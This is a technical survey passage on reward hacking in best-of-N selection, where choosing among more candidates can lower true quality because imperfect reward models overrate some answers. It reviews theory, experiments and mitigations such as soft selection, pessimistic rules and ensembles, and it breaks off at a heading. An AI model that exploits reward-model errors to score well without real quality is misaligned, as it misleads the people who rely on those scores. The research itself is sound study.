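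## When more samples make the selected answer worse

With an imperfect reward model, accuracy may rise with the first few candidates and then fall as the system draws more. Reward hacking by selection is this fall in true quality as the number of candidates, N, grows. It happens because the highest scores go to candidates the reward model overrates. Selection doesn't train the generator or the reward model, so going back to a smaller N restores the earlier accuracy.

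Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate tends to have a score that overstates its quality. This alone doesn't make the selected answer worse, since true quality can keep rising even as the overstatement grows. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking" only when N is past the point where scores keep rising but true quality falls. The overrated candidates are ordinary random samples that happened to score well, so the term doesn't imply a deliberate trick.

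### From score ranks to accuracy

Whether the selected answer gets worse with more samples depends on how good the candidates are at each level of the ranking. A candidate's score quantile u is the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score lower. Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at quantile u, or the share that are right if answers are simply right or wrong. V(N) is the expected true quality of the answer that best-of-N selection returns.

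If there are no ties, a random candidate is equally likely to land at any quantile. When one candidate lands at u, the other N − 1 all score lower with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging Q with these weights gives

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The quality of the selected answer is a weighted average of the quality at every score level. With one candidate, all levels count equally. As the number of candidates N grows, the weight shifts toward the highest scores. The selected answer's average score quantile is N/(N + 1), which is 0.94 for 16 candidates and 0.996 for 256. The same weighted average applies to a whole benchmark if Q is the average over its questions.

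Suppose that 40% of the candidates scoring below the 90th percentile are correct, 80% of those between the 90th and the 99th, and only 10% of those in the top 1%. The table shows which of these groups the highest-scoring candidate comes from.

| N | Below the 90th percentile | 90th to 99th | Top 1% | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 0.62 |
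| 64 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.15 |

Accuracy peaks at 19 samples, and from 74 samples on it is lower than with a single sample. Yet the reward model looks useful by ordinary measures. The top-scoring tenth of candidates are correct 73% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best. Gui and colleagues show that its expected contribution is

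$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

Here u^N is the chance that all N existing candidates lie below level u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lies above it. In the example, Q rises by 0.4 at the 90th percentile and falls by 0.7 at the 99th, so the contribution is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9^N − 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99^N. The positive term starts larger but shrinks faster, so the total turns negative at N = 19.

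So accuracy cannot fall as N grows if Q never falls. For right-or-wrong answers to a single question, this condition means that the ROC curve is concave. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does, so if Q rises and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that best-of-N quality has at most one peak or trough, whatever the true quality looks like. The example shows that this holds only under some condition on Q. If the top-scoring 0.01% of candidates were always correct, accuracy would rise to about 0.63, fall to about 0.15 near N = 440, and then climb again, passing 0.9 at about N = 22,000. A peak at small N therefore does not prove that larger N is always worse.

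Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates is more accurate than drawing one if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At very large N, accuracy depends only on the candidates at the top of the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) combines the direction of change at small N with the direction at very large N to get four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

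### Why the top of the ranking can be bad

Suppose a score equals true quality plus an error that does not depend on quality. A very high score then has two possible explanations, high quality or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In this example, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and half of the candidates are correct. A wrong candidate scores 4 when the reward model's error is 4, and a correct one when the error is 3. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 3 is about 33 times as likely as an error of 4, so a candidate that scores 4 is correct with probability 33/34, or 97%. The table repeats the calculation for other scores and for two distributions in which large errors are more common.

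| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The Laplace distribution here has scale 1, so an error one point larger is 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is, and a higher score stops adding evidence. The heavy-tailed column uses a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, where an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

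Gui and colleagues prove the general result for quality that lies within fixed limits and errors independent of it:

- With Gaussian errors, quality approaches the best possible as N grows.
- With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the generator's average and the best possible.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the generator's average. If selection helped at some smaller N, there must be a best N, and going far beyond it wastes the whole gain.

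In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the selected answer's quality never declined when the scoring errors were Gaussian or Laplace, but it always did when they followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. More accurate scores delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality only from 12 candidates to 32.

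Even Gaussian errors can be harmful if they are larger for wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct candidates average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong candidates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one 71% of the time. But about 1 in 32,000 wrong candidates scores above 6, compared with 1 in 3.5 million correct ones. With enough candidates, the highest scorer is almost always wrong, so picking it is worse than picking at random.

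Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the best wrong candidate catches up with the best correct one. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of correct candidates' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of wrong ones. If μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, the crossover is roughly at

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

In the example, the formula gives about 7. If the wrong candidates' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would give about 3,000. The formula only approximates the turning point, but it shows how strongly that point depends on a modest difference in spread.

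### Defects that small tests miss

A defect in the top fraction d of the reward model's ranking can affect the selected answer only if at least one of the N candidates falls in that fraction. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − d)^N. For a defect in the top 0.1%, it is about 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The defect therefore rarely affects the selected answer until N approaches 1/d, which is 1,000 in this example.

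A severe defect can make accuracy start falling with fewer candidates. In the example with a bad top 1%, accuracy began to fall at 19 candidates, when there was only a 17% chance that at least one came from the bad region. By then, further candidates added so little benefit that even this risk outweighed it.

Rare scoring mistakes can also stay hidden when N is small. Gui and colleagues show that if even a tiny share of candidates receives heavy-tailed errors, those candidates eventually get the highest scores as N grows. Halving their share only doubles the N at which this becomes noticeable.

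### The gold-reward experiments

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw in 2021, beyond about 400 solutions per problem, was an early example. For open-ended answers, measuring such a curve takes an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a model stand in for the people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They called it the gold reward model.
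2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.
4. They used each proxy for best-of-N selection and recorded the gold score of the winner.

As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the output from what the generator normally produces. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes the answers it returns. The winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1) instead of 1, so

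$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence is 0 for one candidate, 1.8 for 16, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. After the first few candidates, increasing it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many candidates.

The formula is exact only if no two candidates are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is an upper bound and proposed a closer estimate. For example, if a generator has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.2 for 64 candidates and keeps growing as candidates are added. It is close to the true value for long answers that almost never repeat word for word.

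With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, but the gain does not disappear until about 24 million. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

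Larger proxies and more training data produced higher gold scores and smaller declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked responses hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also raised the gold score and then lowered it, but it moved the output much further from the original model for the same gain. The same KL divergence can therefore carry different risks under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the gold-score curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

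If true quality X and the proxy's error Z were independent and both Gaussian, a higher proxy score would always mean higher expected quality. Each extra point of score would add Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of expected quality, or half a point if the variances were equal. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that the proxies' errors must have had some other form.

A limitation of this design is that the gold score also comes from a reward model, so a decline shows that the two models' scores diverge on the top-ranked answers. An answer that both models score highly counts as a success even if people would dislike it.

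Later work has used the same approach to study how much training data a proxy needs. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and N goes up to 8,192. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach at any N. For M comparisons, this peak grew roughly as √(log M). In their theoretical model, the gain from selection is at most about

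$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more candidates cannot raise this limit, but more preference data can. The returns are small, though, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiments support slow growth better than they support this exact formula. For the smallest proxy trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, and plain log M explained 99.0%.

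### How often accuracy falls

Gold-reward experiments often use small, weak proxies to make the decline visible. In October 2026, Gui and colleagues reported how often the decline occurs with 13 published reward models. They tested each model on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. A public dataset supplied 32 responses per question from four language models from 2024.

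In six of the 65 pairs, the top eighth of the ranking contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole set did. All six were in programming:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best N | Points lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 |
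| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus met the strict criterion of a rise followed by a statistically significant fall. The last four did best with a single sample, so selecting from more samples made results worse from the start. Their rank accuracy was below 0.5, so wrong programs tended to outscore correct ones across the whole ranking. An ordinary ranking test would have revealed these problems. Rank accuracy predicted where a smaller N would help almost as well as a measure based only on the top of the ranking.

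Nemotron selected worse answers as the number of samples grew, despite having 340 billion parameters. The generator mattered as well. When the reward model Eurus scored programs by Llama-3-8B, those in the top eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were correct 13 points less often. A value of N that is safe for one generator may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same task and reward model.

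Gui and colleagues also ran their own mathematics tests with up to 256 candidates, pairing each of four reward models with two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the eight curves fell significantly when the reward models received their normal input.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found larger declines. They used a small generator, Llama-3.2-3B, and mainly a reward model from 2023 called OASST:

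| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the top-scoring answer among 512 was almost never correct. With two newer Skywork reward models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Gui and colleagues had tested the larger model on the same benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter generator and up to 256 candidates, and found a drop of only 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Since the reward model and the questions were the same, the difference must come from the generator, the larger number of candidates or other details of the setup.

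Yano and colleagues tested much larger sets of candidates, using six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. With more samples, the selected answers improved steadily in some settings but leveled off or got worse in others. Declines were especially common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, which Yano and colleagues take as evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice.

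The variance is weaker evidence than the falling curves because it depends on unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, and best-of-N selection ignores the low ones. If some wrong answers are garbled and score very low, they increase the variance without putting any wrong answer at the top. The formula for n* assumes Gaussian scores, for which a larger variance always means more extreme high scores too.

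### Selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined the same question in robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Every five control steps, the researchers' system samples up to 75 short sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each in a physics simulator, and executes the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate, for example by adding errors of about 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects.

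Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the average share of episodes that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. Performance declined with more candidates in cases that Khattar and colleagues singled out. Success at handing over a soda fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, though each figure comes from only ten episodes. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

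A separate analysis by Khattar and colleagues shows the mechanism more directly. They took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and considered only movements that the inaccurate simulator predicted to be safe. Choosing the best of the first 5 candidates led to an unsafe movement in 95 decisions, and choosing the best of all 75 did so in 161. The larger set contained more movements that looked safe and productive but were not.

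Robots also make many selections in a row. An episode of 200 control steps involves up to 40 choices. If each choice had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about a third of episodes with 40 choices would contain at least one unsafe movement. A small error at the top of the ranking can therefore matter more for a robot than for a single answer to a question.

### Why the findings differ

Differences in the number of candidates explain part of the disagreement. With 32 candidates, there is a 3% chance that any comes from the top 0.1% of the ranking. With 512 the chance is 40%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Some of the 59 pairs that Gui and colleagues found sound could therefore fail with as many candidates as other researchers used.

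Whether more samples make the selected answer worse also depends on the task and the reward model. All six failures in their count came from programming, where wrong programs can look polished, while the same 13 reward models showed no such failure in mathematics. The clearest declines in mathematics and general text involve reward models that are small, old or trained on limited data. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, used proxies with only 44 million parameters and switched 25% of the training labels in some runs. The errors in the robot experiments were deliberate, so the results show that declines can happen in robot control, but not how often they happen with ordinary verifiers.

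Researchers also count different outcomes as failures. Gui and colleagues required a statistically significant fall in accuracy averaged over all questions. An average can keep rising while accuracy on some questions falls, as in the robot tasks. Khattar and colleagues define reward hacking more broadly, including cases where the score rises but true quality doesn't improve. In one of their examples, a robot almost never placed a frying pan successfully at any N with the inaccurate simulator, so its success rate could hardly fall.

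These results suggest that newer reward models usually cause little or no decline in mathematics with up to a few hundred candidates. They don't support a similar estimate for thousands of candidates or for the strongest models of late 2026, because the studies of language models mostly used small or older generators.

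## Softer selection rules and limits on the number of samples

The simplest protection against bad answers with top scores is to draw fewer candidates. Other methods keep N large but change the selection rule so that it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring candidate. All of these methods have a setting to tune, and tuning it well usually requires some candidates whose true quality is known.

### Picking at random, with a preference for high scores

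Soft best-of-N selection gives every candidate a chance of winning, and a higher score means a better chance. Candidate i wins with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j/T}}$$

T is a temperature, separate from the one the generator uses to sample tokens. As T approaches 0, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N selection. As T grows, the rule approaches a random pick among the N candidates.

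Suppose three candidates score 1, 2 and 4. At T = 1 their weights are e¹ ≈ 2.7, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the rule picks the top candidate 84% of the time. At T = 4 the weights are 1.28, 1.65 and 2.72, and the rule picks that candidate only 48% of the time.

| Score | Best-of-3 | Soft, T = 1 | Soft, T = 4 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% | 23% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 11% | 29% | 33% |
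| 4 | 100% | 84% | 48% | 33% |

If only the candidate that scored 2 is correct, best-of-3 selection always fails, while soft selection succeeds 11% or 29% of the time. If only the top candidate is correct, soft selection lowers the success rate from 100% to 84% or 48%. So for a given set of candidates, soft selection helps only when the top scorer is less likely to be correct than the others are on average, weighted by their chances of being selected.

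Unlike ordinary best-of-N selection, the soft rule depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature T, so a value of T that suits one reward model may be wrong for another.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They set up the reward model so that higher scores meant lower true quality, but only among its top-ranked answers. When this error affected the top 5% of answers, soft selection at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N selection, starting at about 50 candidates. In their tests with trained reward models, some models' scores conflicted with true quality across the whole ranking, and the best setting was to pick at random.

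Khattar and colleagues tried four temperatures in robot experiments with 75 candidates per decision, and the gains were modest. The best temperature raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulator made the robot arm respond too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when the arm responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were noisy. The best temperature was different for each kind of error, and the softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because each is the best of four results, based on 600 episodes per temperature.

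### A random number of candidates

Soft selection has two settings, N and T. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates.

Best-of-Poisson is meant to approximate the ideal compromise between scoring high and staying close to the generator. For a given average score, the ideal distribution of answers has the smallest possible KL divergence from the generator's own. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/T). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the same distribution. Computing it exactly is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible answers. If the scores are first converted to quantiles, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds the ideal by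 at most 0.007.

Best-of-Poisson does not protect against a bad reward model. With an average of 16 candidates, the answer it selects has an average score quantile of 0.938, close to the 0.941 for best-of-16. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the true quality of its answers also rose and then fell as the average number of candidates grew.

### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

The protection has to come from choosing the setting well. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, needs a set of candidates with both reward-model scores and true quality. It converts the scores to quantiles, calculates how the expected true quality changes with the setting, and solves for the point where the change is zero. For best-of-N selection, with Q(u) as the average true quality at quantile u, the condition is

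$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

In soft selection, lowering the temperature helps as long as higher scores still go with higher true quality among the answers the rule returns. It stops helping when score and quality are uncorrelated among those answers.

In the earlier example, 40% of candidates below the 90th percentile are correct, as are 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles and 10% of those in the top 1%. Solving the equation gives N = 18.8, which rounds to 19, the true peak. But HedgeTune relies on the claim that there is at most one turning point. In the variant where the top 0.01% are always correct, the equation has a second solution at the trough near N = 440, and a search that found this solution would return one of the worst values of N.

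HedgeTune also requires a measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The chosen setting then also depends on the errors of that judge or reward model.

### A pessimistic rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule that limits how much selection can favor any one answer. It has a caution setting β and works as follows:

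1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) over the candidates equals 1.
3. Go through the candidates one by one, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (r − c)/β), and return the first one accepted.

For scores of 1, 2 and 4 and β = 1, the cutoff is 1.5. The weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so the candidates' chances of being selected are 0%, 17% and 83%. At β = 4, the cutoff is −1.67 and the chances are 22%, 31% and 47%. Soft selection at temperatures 1 and 4 gives similar chances.

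The two rules differ more with many candidates, because the pessimistic rule's weights grow linearly with the score and soft selection's grow exponentially. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it is under the generator, however many candidates are drawn. Soft selection with T = 0.1 can make a rare answer up to about 22,000 times as likely, so it can favor an answer with a mistakenly high score far more than the pessimistic rule can.

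Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and true quality on the generator's ordinary answers. Even when ε² is small, errors on rare answers can be large. With ε = 0.01, one answer in 100 could have a score that is 0.1 too high, or one in 10,000 could be worthless but get a perfect score. In general, errors on a fraction 1/N of the answers can be as large as √N·ε, and best-of-N selection tends to pick answers whose scores are too high.

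They compare each rule with a target distribution of good answers. C is the average factor by which the target makes its answers more likely than the generator does. For a target that returns only correct answers, in the generator's proportions, C is 1/p. With quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guaranteed limits on how far each rule falls short of the target are

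$$\text{best-of-}N:\ \frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic rule, best }\beta:\ \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

As N grows, the first term for best-of-N selection falls because the rule is more likely to find a good answer, but the second grows because it also finds more errors. Even at the best N, the sum is about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C near 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the pessimistic rule. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better rate than √C·ε, and that best-of-N selection cannot achieve that rate in general, whatever N is.

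For each β, the pessimistic rule's expected quality also doesn't fall below a fixed floor as N grows, though it can still decline toward that floor.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 selection with the pessimistic rule on three benchmarks, using Phi-3-Mini as the generator and four reward models. The pessimistic rule did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the weak reward model OASST, best-of-N selection lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the generator alone, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N selection raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic rule did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The setup also favored the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a value where best-of-N selection is most vulnerable.

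### Is best-of-N selection optimal?

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They proved that best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers, both co-written by Adam Block, measure success and error differently, so their results don't contradict each other.

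Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by the expected true quality of its answers. Sriraman and Block judge it by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. Suppose one rule always returns an answer at the 99th percentile of true quality, while another returns one at the 99.9th percentile 95% of the time and a median answer otherwise. The first has the higher win rate, 99% against 97.4%. But if the median answer has quality 1, the 99th percentile 5 and the 99.9th percentile 10, the second has the higher expected quality, 9.55 against 5. Win rate rises very little when a rule finds a rare, extremely good answer instead of a merely good one, and the proof against best-of-N selection depends on such rare answers.

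The second difference is how they measure the reward model's error. Sriraman and Block use the pairwise error e, roughly the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order. They argue that this fits reward models better, since most are trained on comparisons and best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 greatly increases the squared error but does not change which answer is selected. Neither measure is stricter in general. If many answers have almost the same quality, tiny scoring errors can put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

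Under these assumptions, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N selection falls short of the target's win rate by at most

$$N e + E_N$$

where E_N is the share of the target's probability that lies beyond N times the generator's own. Selection makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so it makes wrongly ordered pairs at most about N times as common. That accounts for the first term. E_N is the part of the target that N candidates cannot reproduce. If the target returns only correct answers and 10% of the generator's answers are correct, E_N falls to zero at N = 10. Sriraman and Block prove that in the worst case no rule based on sampling and scoring can do essentially better than the best value of this sum.

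Much of the dispute disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. If the generator is right with probability p and the selected answer is right with probability a, the win rate is 1/2 + (a − p)/2, so a more accurate rule always has a higher win rate. Huang and colleagues themselves prove that best-of-N selection with a tuned N is close to optimal in this case, and they suggest that this is why their experiments show few clear differences. The pairwise bound is weak here if the scores take many values, because half an error is counted whenever the reward model scores one of two correct answers above the other. With right-or-wrong answers, that alone makes e at least 0.25.

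According to both papers, too large an N causes reward hacking. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. Up to N = M, this is ordinary best-of-N selection. Beyond that, extra candidates only make the estimate of the top 1/M more precise, and the limit on the shortfall becomes Me + E_M + 1/N, which doesn't grow with N. They also construct cases in which the pessimistic rule has a much larger shortfall in win rate than their rule, but they report no experiments. Because M needs tuning too, they expect ordinary best-of-N selection to remain the most common choice where performance doesn't have to hold up at large N.

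### The rules on one example

The example with a bad top 1% shows how the rules compare at their best settings. For soft selection and the pessimistic rule, the scores are quantiles between 0 and 1. The last three rows assume a very large number of candidates.

| Rule | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 19 | 62% |
| Best-of-Poisson | 19 candidates on average | 62% |
| Soft best-of-N | T = 0.05 | 62% |
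| Pessimistic rule | β = 0.007 | 68% |
| Random pick from the top share | M = 10 | 73% |

Best-of-19 selection takes 17% of its answers from the top 1% of scores, where the answers are bad, and another 14% from below the 90th percentile. A random pick from the top tenth takes 10% from the top 1% and none from below the 90th percentile. With 256 candidates, the random pick would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 15% for best-of-256 selection.

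This ranking depends on the example. If the top 1% were always correct, the accuracy of best-of-N selection would approach 100%, while a random pick from the top 10% would stay at 82%. A poor choice of M can also undo the benefit. With M = 100 in the original example, accuracy would still fall from 36% at N = 100 toward 10% as N grows. The guarantee only limits the damage, and when M is this large, the limit is too loose to be useful.

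### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

These rules use only the scores. Yu and colleagues also look at how unusual an answer is, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors on answers unlike those they learned from. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the generator's ordinary answers. Its prediction error, α, tends to be larger for answers unlike those it was trained on. The system then returns the candidate with the highest value of

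$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Yu and colleagues prove that the method improves on best-of-N selection, but their proof covers only a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function and several other conditions hold.

In their experiments, they trained the small network on GSM8K only. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates:

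| Benchmark | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. Those results reflect how poor the OASST scores were as much as the merits of the penalty.

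Part of the gain may also come from formatting. One problem asks for the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's, so it gave a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th place. But it had also ignored the required format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar.

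Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's activations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, because they also predicted the activations well for unusual answers. The penalty was much less useful when the activations came from a random network instead of the reward model.

The penalty applies to unusual insights as well as unusual mistakes. If the generator solves a hard problem only once in a thousand attempts, the correct solution may be one of the least familiar candidates.

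### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models give one candidate scores of 9, 3 and 3, and another 5, 4.5 and 4.5. Ranking by the average puts the first candidate ahead, 5 to 4.67. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 4.5 to 3, because it ignores the first candidate's single high score. A compromise is to subtract a penalty from the average based on how much the scores differ. Since reward models can have different zero points and scales, their scores need to be converted to a common scale before they are combined.

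Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that the models make different ones. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of K models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Taking the lowest score also helps less when the models' errors are correlated. If five models each overrate 1% of wrong answers, all five will overrate the same wrong answer only once in 10 billion cases if their errors are independent, but 1% of the time if the errors come from a shared bias, such as scoring polished prose too highly.

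Rare, very large errors also limit averaging. One score that is 100 points too high raises the average of five by 20. Using the lowest score is safer, but if every model's errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the lowest score's error is still heavy-tailed, though much less so. Gui and colleagues' theorem on error tails implies that the decline would then return at a larger N.

Gui and colleagues credit Coste and colleagues (2023) with showing that ensembles reduce overoptimization in some settings. Eisenstein and colleagues titled their paper from the same year *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Ensembles can also combine verifiers other than reward models.

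### Adapting to the shape of the scores

The danger depends on how common very large errors are, so a system could estimate this and adjust its caution. Best-of-Tails, a method by Hsu and colleagues (2026) that Gui and colleagues describe, does so from the scores alone, using the Hill estimator. This estimator divides each of the highest scores by the next score below them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. A larger value indicates a heavier tail. If the next score is 2, top scores of 8 and 4 give an estimate of 1.04, while 2.2 and 2.1 give 0.07. The method uses the estimate to choose a rule between an optimistic extreme, which favors the highest scores, and a pessimistic one.

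Best-of-Tails doesn't need labeled answers, so it is easier to use than HedgeTune. But the shape of the score distribution isn't enough to tell whether the high-scoring answers are good, because a few exceptional answers can produce the same heavy tail as a few large scoring errors. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of the high scores was a poor guide to which reward models needed a smaller N. They lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself.

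### Why average accuracy can miss a bad top

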